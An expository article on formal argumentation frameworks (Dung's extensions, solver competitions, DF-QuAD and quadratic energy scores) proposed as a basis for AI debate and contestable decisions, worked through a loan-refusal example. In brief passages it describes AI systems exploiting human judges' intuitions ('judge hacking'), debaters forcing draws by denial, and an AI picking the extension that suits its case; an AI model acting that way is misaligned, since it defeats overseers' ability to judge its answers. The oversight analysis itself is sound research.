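# Formal argumentation frameworks as a basis for adversarial oversight of AI

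## Arguments as graphs, and why they are proposed for overseeing AI

Formal argumentation, also called computational argumentation, is a branch of artificial intelligence that represents a dispute as a graph. Each point is an argument, and arrows show which arguments count against others and, in some versions, which support others. A mathematical rule determines from the arrows which arguments a reasonable person could accept. The field grew out of attempts in the 1980s and 1990s to formalise everyday reasoning, in which people draw conclusions from incomplete information and withdraw them when they learn more. Some researchers now propose it for the newer problem of how a person can check an AI system's answer that they could not have produced themselves.

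### The oversight problem and two proposed remedies

Some tasks are easy to supervise because a human can demonstrate them. Others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, are too hard for a human to demonstrate, but the human can still recognise success. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses a harder class, where the human cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle. The paper's example is a move by the Go program AlphaZero. Only a player roughly as strong as AlphaZero can judge the move directly.

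*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a more current case, in which an AI agent carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The brief is open-ended, and the agent makes many choices that could plausibly have gone otherwise. It also has to respect unwritten requirements, such as not calculating statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then building the paper around the most surprising one. A reader of the finished paper may see only one clean result, and even an expert would find the work very hard to judge. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Reading more carefully may not solve it, because people judge partly by prior beliefs and intuitions, which an advanced AI system may learn to exploit. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls this failure "judge hacking".

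Irving and colleagues proposed overseeing AI through debate between two AI systems. Both systems see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards each system only for winning, which should push each to expose the other's errors. In one example, two debaters advise the judge on a holiday, with Alice proposing Alaska and Bob proposing Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge needs to follow only one line of objections and replies to its end, rather than survey all possible destinations. The scheme depends on the paper's central claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues regard whether that claim holds in any given setting as an empirical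 question.

The other remedy is to make decisions contestable, so that the people they affect can challenge the grounds and have the decision corrected if the challenge succeeds. The European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, already includes a right to contest certain automated decisions. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) lists four requirements for such a right to mean much in practice. The system must explain its decisions, the challenger must give grounds, the two must have a way to interact, and the system must be able to correct any faults the challenge exposes. Research on explainable AI has typically stopped at explanation. This position paper acknowledges that building an end-to-end contestable system will still take considerable engineering work.

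The two remedies serve different people: a debate judge who wants to know which answer is right, and a refused applicant who wants a particular decision reversed. Both remedies require someone to work out which claims and replies to accept. Irving and colleagues leave this to the judge, whose instructions might be as loose as choosing the debater who said the most useful true thing. Formal argumentation offers an explicit rule that a third party can reapply and get the same result.

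### Arguments, attacks and supports

Leofante and colleagues illustrate contestability with a bank whose model lends only to people in continuous employment, and which treats any career break as an interruption. The model turns down an applicant who took a break. On learning the reason, the applicant objects that the employer had encouraged the break for training. Slightly adapted, and with two further replies added, the dispute runs:

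- (a) "Refuse the loan, because the applicant was not continuously employed."
- (b) "The break was training the employer asked for, so it should not count." This attacks a.
- (c) "The employer's letter saying so is unsigned and should not be relied on." This attacks b.
- (d) "The employer confirmed the letter in a call that the bank's staff logged." This attacks c.

Formal argumentation starts from the ordinary sense of an argument as a claim with reasons for it. *Computational Argumentation* (Prakken, 2025), a course reader from Utrecht University, describes an argument as a tentative proof. For example, knowing that Tweety is a bird gives us good reason to conclude that Tweety flies, until somebody points out that Tweety is a penguin. Classical logic doesn't allow this, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added.

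An attack is a directed relation in which one argument, if accepted, counts against another. Prakken distinguishes three kinds of attack. An undermining attack contradicts a premise. A rebutting attack supports the opposite conclusion, as "Grant the loan, because the applicant's savings would cover it" would do to argument a. An undercutting attack disputes that the premises establish the conclusion, without disputing the premises themselves. Argument c is most naturally an undercutter, because its point is only that an unsigned letter is poor evidence, which does not imply that the applicant spent the break on a beach. Argument d likewise disputes that the missing signature makes the letter unreliable, but not that the signature is missing. Argument b is harder to classify. If the premise of a is that employment was not continuous, b contradicts the premise, but if the premise is merely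 that there was a break, b disputes that a break of this kind justifies refusal. People who turn real disputes into graphs constantly have to make such choices.

Support is the opposite of attack: one argument supports another if accepting it counts in favour of the other. "The employer went on paying a salary throughout the course" would support b. Argument d also helps b, but only by removing b's attacker, and it adds no evidence about the training itself. *On the bipolarity in argumentation frameworks*, by Amgoud, Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex, makes support a second relation, independent of attack, to keep these two kinds of help separate. In one of its examples, reporters discuss whether to publish information about a person. The fact that the information concerns public health supports publishing it, while the fact that the person is a minister, and so a public figure, helps only by answering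 the objection about privacy.

The step that turned all this into mathematics was to stop looking inside the arguments. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, defined an argumentation framework as a pair $AF = (AR, attacks)$, where $AR$ is a set of arguments and $attacks \subseteq AR \times AR$ lists the ordered pairs in which the first argument attacks the second. For the loan,

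$$AR = \{a, b, c, d\}, \qquad attacks = \{(b,a), (c,b), (d,c)\}.$$

The graph leaves out the bank, the letter and the phone call. Dung calls an argument an "abstract entity" whose role depends entirely on its relations to other arguments. In a later handbook chapter, Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin call this an extreme simplification that removes every feature of an argument except its identity.

This simplification makes the framework general. Baroni, Toni and Verheij (2020), in a retrospective on Dung's paper 25 years later, describe short debates on vegetarianism, vaccination and the choice between two drugs. In the drug debate, argument A recommends the first drug because the guidelines prescribe it, and B recommends the second because it did better in a recent trial. C cites experts who find the trial's evidence insufficient, and D cites other experts who find it sufficient. A and B attack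 each other, C and D attack each other, and C attacks B. The other two debates have the same arrows, so anything proved about the graph holds for all three. However, the rule does not take the arguments' content into account. The fact that an argument is silly does not affect the result until somebody records it as another argument, a missing arrow or a lower score.

### Four stages from dispute to decision

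Amgoud and colleagues divide argumentation into three steps: building the arguments and their interactions, valuing them, and selecting the acceptable ones. When an AI system's output leads to an action, it helps to count the decision to act as a separate stage. The four stages are then building the graph, assessing the arguments, computing the result, and deciding what to do.

To build the graph, a person or program identifies the arguments and decides which ones attack or support which others. Doing this from ordinary text is called argument mining. It involves noticing, for example, that the complaint about the signature bears directly on b, and on a only through b.

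Assessing the arguments means weighing each one before its place in the graph has any effect. The simplest frameworks treat all arguments as equally strong. Prakken lets an attack succeed only if the attacker is not weaker than its target. A bank, for example, might hold that a logged call outweighs a missing signature. Other frameworks give each argument a base score, a number from 0 to 1 for its strength before its attackers and supporters are taken into account. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) also gives each arrow a weight. According to the paper, changing a base score changes how far one initially believes an argument, and changing an arrow's weight changes how relevant it is to the discussion.

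The third stage applies an acceptability semantics, a rule that takes the graph and returns the sets of arguments that can reasonably be accepted together. (Some systems use a rule that returns numerical strengths instead.) In the loan example, d is accepted because nothing attacks it, and c is rejected because d attacks it. That leaves b with no accepted attacker, so b is accepted and a is rejected. If the arguments are added one at a time, a is accepted alone, rejected after b, accepted again after c and rejected again after d, so the verdict depends on where the exchange stops. Graphs in which arguments attack each other in a circle need more careful rules than chains like this one.

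Someone still has to decide whether to grant the loan, because defeating argument *a* removes only one reason for refusing and the bank may have others. Some researchers would leave that decision entirely to a person. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes systems that set out competing hypotheses with the evidence for and against each, because people who receive a recommendation followed by an explanation tend either to rely on it too heavily or to dismiss it. In the paper's made-up medical example, the computation ranks antiviral drugs and antibiotics equal at 0.40, ahead of a bronchodilator at 0.31, and a doctor would have to choose the treatment.

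*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArgLLMs, a method that automates all four stages. Given the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain, a language model wrote one argument for it and one against, and rated them 0.85 and 0.70. A fixed formula turned these ratings into a strength of 0.75 for the claim. Since that exceeds 0.5, the system answered "true". The same model had answered "false" both when asked directly and when told to reason step by step. The formula is deterministic and open to inspection, but the language model supplied the arguments and their ratings, and Freedman and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.5 as a suitable value without tuning it.

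In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) are drawn mainly to this division of labour, in which language models propose arguments and a separate program, a solver, determines which ones stand. Suppose a system recommends a medicine because the symptoms match a certain condition and the medicine treats that condition. If a physician adds that this patient has a contraindication, the solver recomputes the whole graph, and the recommendation may change. A user can also tell a chatbot that it is wrong, but as Freedman and colleagues point out, nothing guarantees that the correction will have the intended effect.

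### Acceptable and true

Suppose the employer's letter was forged, the caller who confirmed it was a friend of the applicant, and the training never happened. The bank's staff logged the call in good faith. The graph is the same as before, so computing acceptability correctly still makes d acceptable, c unacceptable and b acceptable. The case for refusal therefore fails even though b is false.

This is not a defect in the rule. Prakken writes that argumentation semantics are "not concerned with truth of propositions" but with whether one is justified in accepting them. Baroni, Toni and Verheij similarly distinguish accepting from believing: a person may accept a supreme court's decision without believing it to be right. Whether an argument is acceptable depends on the graph, which contains only what someone has put there. A fifth argument, "The call did not come from the employer's number",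 would defeat d, so c would be accepted, b would be rejected and the refusal would be back in force. Until someone makes that argument, the graph is the same as it would be if the call had been genuine.

A guarantee about the third stage therefore holds only for the arguments and arrows already in the graph. An overseer wants to know whether the answer is right, and that requires someone to find the missing attack. In AI debate, this is the opponent's job. The central claim of Irving and colleagues, in graph terms, is a conjecture that when one debater relies on a falsehood, the other can find an attack on it that the judge will recognise as sound. This is why they let a debate continue after the judge feels sure, until one side has no further reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. In the loan case there may be no such opponent. The applicant has good reason to keep quiet about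 the call, so the fifth argument enters the graph only if someone at the bank thinks to check the number.

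## How a framework decides which arguments to accept

Dung builds the theory on the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". In the loan dispute, d has the last word, and the verdicts on c, b and a follow in turn. The saying doesn't help when two arguments attack each other, because neither has the last word. For such cases Dung defined several acceptability semantics, which give the same verdicts on every finite graph without cycles but can give different verdicts on other graphs.

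### Dung's definitions

All of them rest on two conditions. A set $S$ of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member or itself, so that there are no $A, B \in S$ with $(A,B) \in attacks$. And $S$ defends an argument $A$ if it contains an answer to every attack on $A$:

$$\text{for every } B \text{ with } (B,A) \in attacks \text{ there is a } C \in S \text{ with } (C,B) \in attacks.$$

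In the loan graph, $\{d\}$ defends b, because c is the only attacker of b and d attacks c. The empty set defends d, since there is no attack to answer. The characteristic function $F$ collects everything that a set defends:

$$F(S) = \{A \in AR : S \text{ defends } A\}.$$

A conflict-free set that defends all its own members, so that $S \subseteq F(S)$, is admissible. A person who holds an admissible position can answer every objection in the graph from within that position. This is a low bar, and even the empty set clears it. The four main semantics each ask for more:

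- A **complete extension** is a conflict-free set with $S = F(S)$. It contains every argument it defends and no others.
- The **grounded extension** is the smallest set with $S = F(S)$. Every graph has exactly one, and every complete extension contains it.
- A **preferred extension** is an admissible $S$ for which no admissible $T$ satisfies $S \subsetneq T$. In words, nobody can enlarge the position and still defend all of it.
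- A **stable extension** is a conflict-free $S$ such that every $A \in AR \setminus S$ has an attacker in $S$. It attacks everything it leaves out.

Every stable extension is preferred and every preferred extension is complete, but neither statement holds in reverse.

Dung's Fundamental Lemma states that adding an argument to an admissible set that already defends it never creates a conflict. Suppose $S$ is admissible and defends $A$, but $A$ attacks some $B$ in $S$. Since $S$ defends $B$, some member $C$ of $S$ attacks $A$. But $S$ also defends $A$, so some member of $S$ attacks $C$, which contradicts the assumption that $S$ is conflict-free. Similar reasoning rules out an attack from $B$ on $A$. So a person who starts with the empty set and keeps adding arguments that the set defends never has to remove one. Since the empty set is admissible, every graph also has at least one preferred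 extension, though the empty set may be the only one.

Many authors prefer to label each argument. An argument is *in* exactly when all its attackers are out, *out* exactly when at least one attacker is in, and *undecided* otherwise. These labellings are equivalent to complete extensions. A complete extension becomes a labelling when its members are labelled in, the arguments it attacks out, and the rest undecided, and the in-arguments of any labelling that obeys the rules form a complete extension. The grounded extension corresponds to the labelling with the most undecided arguments, a preferred extension to one whose set of in-arguments cannot be enlarged, and a stable extension to one with no undecided arguments. Labels are useful to an overseer because they distinguish arguments defeated by an accepted argument from those that remain undecided, while an extension leaves out both without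 distinguishing them.

### The loan dispute step by step

To compute the grounded extension of a finite graph, apply $F$ to the empty set, then to the result, and continue until nothing changes. For the loan dispute:

$$F(\emptyset) = \{d\}, \qquad F(\{d\}) = \{b, d\}, \qquad F(\{b,d\}) = \{b,d\}.$$

As before, b and d are in, and a and c, which they attack, are out.

Take away d, the logged phone call, and run the same procedure:

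$$F(\emptyset) = \{c\}, \qquad F(\{c\}) = \{a, c\}, \qquad F(\{a,c\}) = \{a,c\}.$$

Now c is in, b is out and a is in. All three remaining verdicts have flipped, including the one on a, which is three arrows away from the removed argument. Each round either adds an argument or ends the computation, so a graph with $n$ arguments has at most $n$ rounds that add arguments.

The choice of semantics makes no difference when a graph has no infinite chain of attackers, which for a finite graph means no cycle. Dung proved that such a graph has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) describes a fact-checking method, Qlt-Arg, that meets this condition. One model marks the pairs of retrieved passages that contradict each other, another scores each passage for credibility,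 and the more credible passage in each pair attacks the less credible one. Credibility falls with every attack, so there can be no cycle, and the method's grounded semantics gives the same answer as preferred semantics would. The method is weak on ties, because two contradictory passages with equal scores don't attack each other, and both enter the grounded extension if nothing else attacks them. If the method made them attack each other instead, both would be undecided.

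### Two witnesses who disagree

Suppose the bank asks two people what the applicant did during the break.

- (p) "The applicant was on a training course in Leeds that the employer paid for."
- (q) "The applicant was on a placement in Hull that the employer arranged."
- (r) "The break had nothing to do with the job."
- (s) "The break should not count against the applicant."

The applicant cannot have spent the same months in both cities, so p and q attack each other. Both attack r, and r attacks s.

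Every argument in this graph has an attacker, so $F(\emptyset) = \emptyset$ and the grounded extension is empty. There are two preferred extensions, $\{p, s\}$ and $\{q, s\}$, and both are also stable. In the first, p attacks q in return and defends s by attacking r; in the second, q attacks p and r to the same effect. The argument s belongs to every preferred extension but not to the grounded one, a pattern known as floating acceptance. The set $\{s\}$ is not admissible, because defending s against r requires p or q.

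Dung traced such cases to arguments that both defend and count against the same target along different paths of attacks, which he called controversial. Here, p defends s along a path of two attacks, through r, and counts against s along a path of three, through q and then r. Dung proved that in a graph with no controversial arguments, the grounded extension is exactly what all preferred extensions have in common.

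The bank could accept s without knowing which city the applicant was in, because on either account the break was for work. That reasoning is good if p and q are the only possibilities, but there are many others. Since p and q contradict each other, at least one witness is wrong, which is some reason to check the other's account more carefully. If both are wrong, r is left without a counterargument. Preferred semantics excludes that outcome, because every preferred extension contains either p or q. The verdict on s ought to depend on whether p and q exhaust the possibilities, but the graph doesn't record that.

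### Three attacks in a circle

If three witnesses each say that the next is lying, their statements form a cycle in which x attacks y, y attacks z and z attacks x. Any two of them conflict, so the only conflict-free sets are the empty set, $\{x\}$, $\{y\}$ and $\{z\}$. The empty set attacks nothing, and $\{x\}$ attacks y but not z. The same holds for $\{y\}$ and $\{z\}$ by symmetry, so no conflict-free set attacks everything outside itself and the graph has no stable extension. The set $\{x\}$ is also not admissible, because it can't defend x against the attack from z, and $\{y\}$ and $\{z\}$ fail in the same way. The empty set is therefore the only admissible set, which makes it both the grounded extension and the only preferred one, and all three statements stay undecided.

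Dung argued that a framework can lack a stable extension even when the knowledge base is correct. Many researchers had taken the lack of one as a sign of a mistake. His example is a love triangle in which each of three people prefers the next. Whichever two pair up, one of them would rather be with the person left out, so no stable pairing exists, and a graph that describes the situation correctly has no stable extension.

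A more practical difficulty for oversight is that an unrelated group of arguments can leave the whole graph without a stable extension. If the three witnesses are added to the graph of the loan dispute, with no arrows between the two groups, the grounded extension is still $\{b, d\}$, and so is the only preferred extension, but the combined graph has no stable extension. A single irrelevant argument that attacks itself would have the same effect, so a party who wanted no answer could easily get that result.

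Test graphs often lack a stable extension. The International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA), held every two years, compares solvers, which are programs that compute extensions. Järvisalo, Lehtonen and Niskanen report in *ICCMA 2023* that of 329 test graphs, 206 had a stable extension, 101 had none, and 22 were graphs that no solver could decide. One repair is semi-stable semantics, which selects the admissible sets whose members, together with the arguments they attack, cover as much of the graph as possible. In the combined file it returns $\{b, d\}$.

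### Some extension or every extension

When a graph has several extensions, an argument can be accepted in two senses. It is credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one extension, and sceptically accepted if it belongs to all of them. Under preferred semantics, p and q are accepted only credulously, s is accepted in both senses, and r is accepted in neither. Under grounded semantics, the two senses are equivalent.

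An argument is credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one defensible position, so the credulously accepted arguments may not form a defensible position together. In an example that Dung borrows, Richard Nixon was a Quaker and therefore a pacifist, but also a Republican and therefore not a pacifist. Both arguments are credulously accepted, even though they contradict each other. An argument is sceptically accepted under stable semantics if it belongs to every stable extension. If a graph has no stable extensions, every argument counts as sceptically accepted and none as credulously accepted. As a result, the 2023 competition, which tested one argument per graph, had 140 sceptical acceptances under stable semantics and 120 credulous ones.

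The difficulty of these questions depends heavily on the semantics. The organisers' report on the 2025 competition, in *Proceedings of the Second International Workshop on Argumentation and Applications* (Cocarascu, Doutre and colleagues, 2025), gives the same classification as Järvisalo and colleagues. The row for grounded semantics follows from the procedure above.

| Semantics | Is the argument in some extension? | Is it in every extension? | Is this set an extension? |
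|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | P | P | P |
| Complete | NP-complete | P | P |
| Preferred | NP-complete | $\Pi_2^P$-complete | coNP-complete |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete | P |

A question is in P if the time needed to answer it grows no faster than some fixed power of the graph's size. It is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, although finding one may take exponential time in the worst case, and in coNP if every "no" has such a certificate. Sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics is in $\Pi_2^P$, one level higher, because the natural evidence for a "no" is a preferred extension that leaves the argument out, and checking that a set is preferred is itself coNP-complete. Sceptical acceptance under complete semantics is easy because every complete extension contains the grounded extension.

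An overseer can use these certificates. The competition's 2025 rules require a solver that answers "yes" to a credulous question to supply a witness. For complete semantics, an admissible set containing the argument is enough, and a person could check a small one by hand, attack by attack. A solver that answers "no" to a sceptical question under preferred semantics can supply an admissible set that attacks the argument. Some preferred extension contains that set and therefore cannot contain the argument. No certificate for a sceptical "yes" is known to be always short, and the rules do not require one.

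Even checking one preferred extension can take a lot of computing resources. In 2023, Järvisalo and colleagues checked the solvers' answers by having another program try to enlarge each extension and record a proof when it failed. On the task of finding a preferred extension, ten of these proofs exceeded the available memory.

### The size of graph that solvers handle

The table describes worst cases, and solvers do much better in practice. Most exact solvers translate the question into a logical formula and hand it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for truth values that make the formula true. The latest solver competition ran in 2025, and Wallner announced the final results in February 2026 in *ICCMA 2025*. Solvers had 1,200 seconds for each of 322 graphs, all with at least 100 arguments. *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*, by Apostolakis, Popescu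 and Wallner, reports that the solver mu-toksia won on credulous acceptance under complete semantics, with an average score of 88 seconds, and on sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics, with 127. The credulous result also applies to preferred semantics, because credulous acceptance is the same under both. A timeout counts as 2,400 seconds, so mu-toksia failed on at most 11 graphs for the credulous question and 17 for the sceptical one. The best solvers scored about 98 seconds for finding one preferred extension and 99 for one stable extension, according to the final table in ICCMA's *Results and Data*.

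Most of these graphs are of moderate size. *Diversity of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation* (2026) used 270 graphs from the 2025 collection, each with at most 1,000 arguments, after excluding a few extremely large ones. The 2023 graphs ranged from 100 to 2.5 million arguments. At least one solver answered the credulous question under complete semantics for 314 of the 329 graphs, and the sceptical question under preferred semantics for 303. The pattern of attacks matters more than the number of arguments. The solved graphs for both questions included one with 89,425 arguments, but on the harder semi-stable and related tasks, no solver could solve some random graphs with as few as 301.

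Few disputes that a person would want to oversee come near these sizes, and the organisers left out graphs with fewer than 100 arguments. In 2025 they also tested rule-based argumentation problems modelled on an application at the Dutch National Police, which Apostolakis and colleagues describe as computationally simple for the competition's tasks. Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle for a debate transcript or a single contested decision.

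### Grounded or preferred for an overseer

The case for grounded semantics is strongest when a system will act on the result without further human thought. Each framework has exactly one grounded extension, which anyone can recompute quickly. Every argument in it is either unattacked or defended by a chain of arguments that starts from unattacked ones. Every complete, preferred or stable extension also contains all of these arguments, so a critic who favours one of those semantics can accept them too. Han and colleagues describe three recent systems, ArgCheck, LLM-ASPIC+ and their own Qlt-Arg, that compute a grounded extension to guide a language model's final judgment.

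A drawback of the grounded extension is that it can be empty. This happens in the drug debate from the retrospective on Dung's paper, where every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension doesn't help the doctor choose which drug to prescribe.

Leaving arguments undecided can also favour one side. Suppose the bank adds a fifth argument to the loan dispute, (e) "The log entry is a mistake and no such call took place", and whoever draws the graph records e and d as attacking each other. This denial leaves the whole chain undecided, including the case for refusal. Whether the applicant gets the loan then depends on who bears the burden of proof, which the graph does not specify. An overseer who relies on grounded semantics has to assign that burden in advance, because otherwise a losing debater can force a draw by denying the other side's claims.

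Preferred semantics is more useful to a human judge who has time to investigate, because for the same graph it returns two coherent positions instead of an empty set. One is $\{b, d\}$, in which the call took place and the refusal fails, and the other is $\{a, c, e\}$, in which the call did not take place and the refusal stands. The positions differ on every argument, but only because they differ on whether the call took place, which someone at the bank can check.

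That advantage shrinks as disagreements grow in number. Ten unrelated pairs of arguments that attack each other produce $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ preferred extensions, more than any judge will read. A program that reports only one of them chooses for the judge. The competition's single-extension task accepts any preferred extension, so two solvers can return opposite answers to the same graph and both be correct. If the AI system under examination also picks which extension to display, it can pick the one that suits its case. One safeguard is to compute how much the extensions differ. The method in *Diversity of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation* finds the two extensions of a graph that differ most, though its tests covered admissible, complete and stable semantics and not preferred.

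Another response to rival answers is to accept only the arguments that all preferred extensions share. In practice this may add little to the grounded extension. A solver called harper++ skips the hard computation and reports an argument as sceptically accepted only if it is in the grounded extension. It was right on 300 of the 303 graphs from 2023 with a known answer under preferred semantics. All preferred extensions contained the tested argument in 32 of those graphs, and the grounded extension also contained it in 29 of the 32. Credulous acceptance was far more common, occurring in 153 of the 314 graphs solved for that question. However, most of the graphs came from generators, so they are weak evidence of how often floating acceptance occurs in human disputes, where it is not unusual for two witnesses to tell incompatible stories that support the same conclusion.

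Ideal semantics is a compromise between the two, returning the largest admissible set whose members belong to every preferred extension. This set is unique, like the grounded extension, but it can be larger. For instance, if an argument and its only attacker attack each other, and the attacker also attacks itself, the ideal extension contains the argument but the grounded extension does not. Ideal semantics would not help the applicant with the two witnesses, because s cannot defend itself alone.

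For most oversight, it is sensible to let a system act automatically only on arguments in the grounded extension, and to show a person the preferred extensions when the argument that matters is undecided. With the two witnesses, the bank's staff would see that both accounts clear the applicant but cannot both be true, and they could telephone the employer before deciding.

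## How arguments are given numerical strengths

Under Dung's rules, the logged phone call d defeats the complaint about the signature whether the log is a full recording or a half-legible note. An accepted attacker always defeats its target, so the quality of an argument matters only if someone takes it into account when deciding which attacks to include. This is too coarse for many decisions, and it doesn't rank options that are all acceptable. Potyka (2018), in *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems*, gives the example of a council choosing between a new cycle path and repairs to existing roads, each of which has something in its favour. Once the arguments have numerical scores, the cycle path comes out at 0.72 and the repairs at 0.66.

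A rule that produces such numbers is called a gradual semantics. Many exist, and two widely used ones give opposite results in the loan dispute.

### Scores on arguments and arrows

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF, is a quadruple

$$Q = \langle A, R^-, R^+, \tau \rangle,$$

where $A$ is a finite set of arguments, $R^-$ the attacks and $R^+$ the supports. No pair of arguments is in both relations. The function $\tau : A \to [0,1]$ gives each argument its base score, and a gradual semantics turns these ingredients into a final strength $\sigma(a)$ for each argument, also between 0 and 1.

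The edge-weighted form adds a function $w : R^- \cup R^+ \to [0,1]$, which gives each arrow a weight. Each attacker or supporter then contributes its strength multiplied by the weight of its arrow. An arrow of weight 0 has no effect, and if all the weights are 1, the result is an ordinary QBAF.

The weights keep doubt about an argument separate from doubt about its relevance. Han and colleagues use them this way in one version of their debate method. Without weights, a single number has to represent both doubts. Suppose argument c, that the employer's letter is unsigned, scores 0.6. The bank may be unsure whether the signature is missing, or it may be sure but doubt that a missing signature matters much. The effect on b is the same, but the applicant would answer the first doubt by producing a signed copy and the second by showing that the bank usually accepts unsigned letters.

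### DF-QuAD and quadratic energy

Most gradual semantics work in two steps, which *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (Mossakowski and Neuhaus, 2018) calls aggregation and influence. Aggregation combines the strengths of an argument's attackers and supporters into one number. Influence uses that number to raise or lower the argument's strength from its base score.

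DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate", comes from Rago, Toni and colleagues, in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (2016). It computes a combined attack and a combined support:

$$v^-(a) = 1 - \prod_{b \text{ attacks } a} (1 - \sigma(b)), \qquad v^+(a) = 1 - \prod_{b \text{ supports } a} (1 - \sigma(b)).$$

An empty product equals 1, so an argument without attackers has a combined attack of 0. The final strength is

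$$\sigma(a) = \begin{cases} \tau(a) - \tau(a)\,(v^-(a) - v^+(a)) & \text{if } v^-(a) \ge v^+(a), \\ \tau(a) + (1 - \tau(a))\,(v^+(a) - v^-(a)) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the attack exceeds the support by 0.3, the argument loses 30% of its base score. If the support exceeds the attack by 0.3, the argument gains 30% of the distance between its base score and 1.

Potyka's quadratic energy semantics adds and subtracts strengths instead of multiplying. The "energy" at an argument is

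$$E(a) = \sum_{b \text{ supports } a} \sigma(b) - \sum_{b \text{ attacks } a} \sigma(b),$$

and the final strength is

$$\sigma(a) = \tau(a) + (1 - \tau(a))\,h(E(a)) - \tau(a)\,h(-E(a)), \qquad h(x) = \frac{\max\{x,0\}^2}{1 + \max\{x,0\}^2}.$$

At most one of the two terms with $h$ is nonzero. Positive energy raises the strength towards 1, negative energy lowers it towards 0, and $h$ determines how far it moves. Because $h$ squares the energy, a small energy has very little effect. For example, $h(0.1)$ is about 0.01, while $h(1)$ is 0.5 and $h(2)$ is 0.8. Since $h$ never reaches 1, no amount of attack can reduce the strength of an argument with a positive base score to 0.

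Both formulas are in current use. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) presents both, and *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) uses DF-QuAD for its main experiments with language models.

### The loan dispute in numbers

Suppose the bank gives base scores of 0.8 to a (refuse the loan), 0.7 to b (the employer asked for the training), 0.6 to c (the letter is unsigned) and 0.8 to d (the logged call). It will drop the refusal if the final strength of a is below 0.5. There are no supports and all weights are 1. Nothing attacks d, so d keeps its 0.8, and DF-QuAD gives

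$$\sigma(c) = 0.6 \times (1 - 0.8) = 0.12, \quad \sigma(b) = 0.7 \times (1 - 0.12) = 0.616, \quad \sigma(a) = 0.8 \times (1 - 0.616) \approx 0.307.$$

With the phone call, the refusal falls. Without it, c stays at 0.6, b drops to 0.28, and a ends at 0.576, so the refusal stands. Dung's semantics gave the same pattern.

Under quadratic energy, the call only reduces c to $0.6 \times (1 - h(0.8)) \approx 0.366$. The same calculation gives about 0.617 for b and 0.579 for a, so the refusal stands even with the call.

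| Argument | Base score | DF-QuAD | DF-QuAD without d | Quadratic energy | Quadratic energy without d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.307 | 0.576 | 0.579 | 0.632 |
| b | 0.7 | 0.616 | 0.280 | 0.617 | 0.515 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.120 | 0.600 | 0.366 | 0.600 |
| d | 0.8 | 0.800 | – | 0.800 | – |

With the call included, the two methods give b almost the same strength. They reach opposite decisions because they treat b's attack on a differently. An attack of strength 0.62 removes 62% of a's base score under DF-QuAD but only 28% under quadratic energy. Under quadratic energy, the applicant could not have won by defending b, because even if c's strength fell to zero, b would return to 0.7 and a would still be at 0.54. The applicant would need some support for b or a second objection to a.

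Setting every base score to 1 shows how the two differ. DF-QuAD then assigns 1 to d and b and 0 to c and a, which matches the grounded verdict. With these base scores, it does so on any graph without cycles or supports, because an attacker of strength 1 reduces its target's strength to 0. Quadratic energy assigns 0.61 to a in the same graph, so the refusal keeps more than half its strength despite an objection that nobody can fault. That is hard to accept here, since b, if it is right, defeats a completely. It is more reasonable for the cycle path, where a good objection is one consideration to weigh among others.

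The threshold matters as much as the formula. If it were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the refusal would be overturned under DF-QuAD with or without the phone call, but under quadratic energy only with the call. A strength of 0.58 means different things under the two methods, so there is no reason to expect one threshold to suit both.

Varying an edge's weight shows how much the result depends on that link. If the arrow from d to c has weight $w$, DF-QuAD gives the refusal a strength of about $0.576 - 0.269w$. The refusal is overturned once $w$ exceeds 0.28, so the bank's staff need only agree that the call is at least moderately relevant.

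### Many weak arguments

Suppose ten arguments, each of strength 0.1, attack the same target. DF-QuAD combines them into an attack of

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65,$$

which would bring argument a down from 0.8 to 0.28. One of them alone would bring it to 0.72. Under quadratic energy the contrast is sharper. A single such attacker leaves a at 0.79, but ten have a total energy of −1 and bring it to 0.40, exactly as far as one attacker of strength 1 would.

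The DF-QuAD figure is right if each of the ten objections independently has a 10% chance of being fatal, as with ten unrelated checks on an application that each have a small chance of having found a real error. The chance that at least one is fatal is then 65%. The figure is wrong if the objections all repeat one point. If ten colleagues of the applicant say that the employer asked for the training, and they all got this from the same email, then either the email is right or all ten are wrong. The combined attack should still be 0.1 in this case, even though the graph has ten arrows in both.

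DF-QuAD treats objections as independent even when the graph shows their common source. Suppose an argument faces two objections, and a single reply would defeat both. The argument and the objections have base scores of 1, and the reply has a 50% chance of being right, so the argument should survive with probability 0.5. DF-QuAD reduces each objection to 0.5, combines the two into an attack of 0.75, and leaves the argument with a strength of 0.25.

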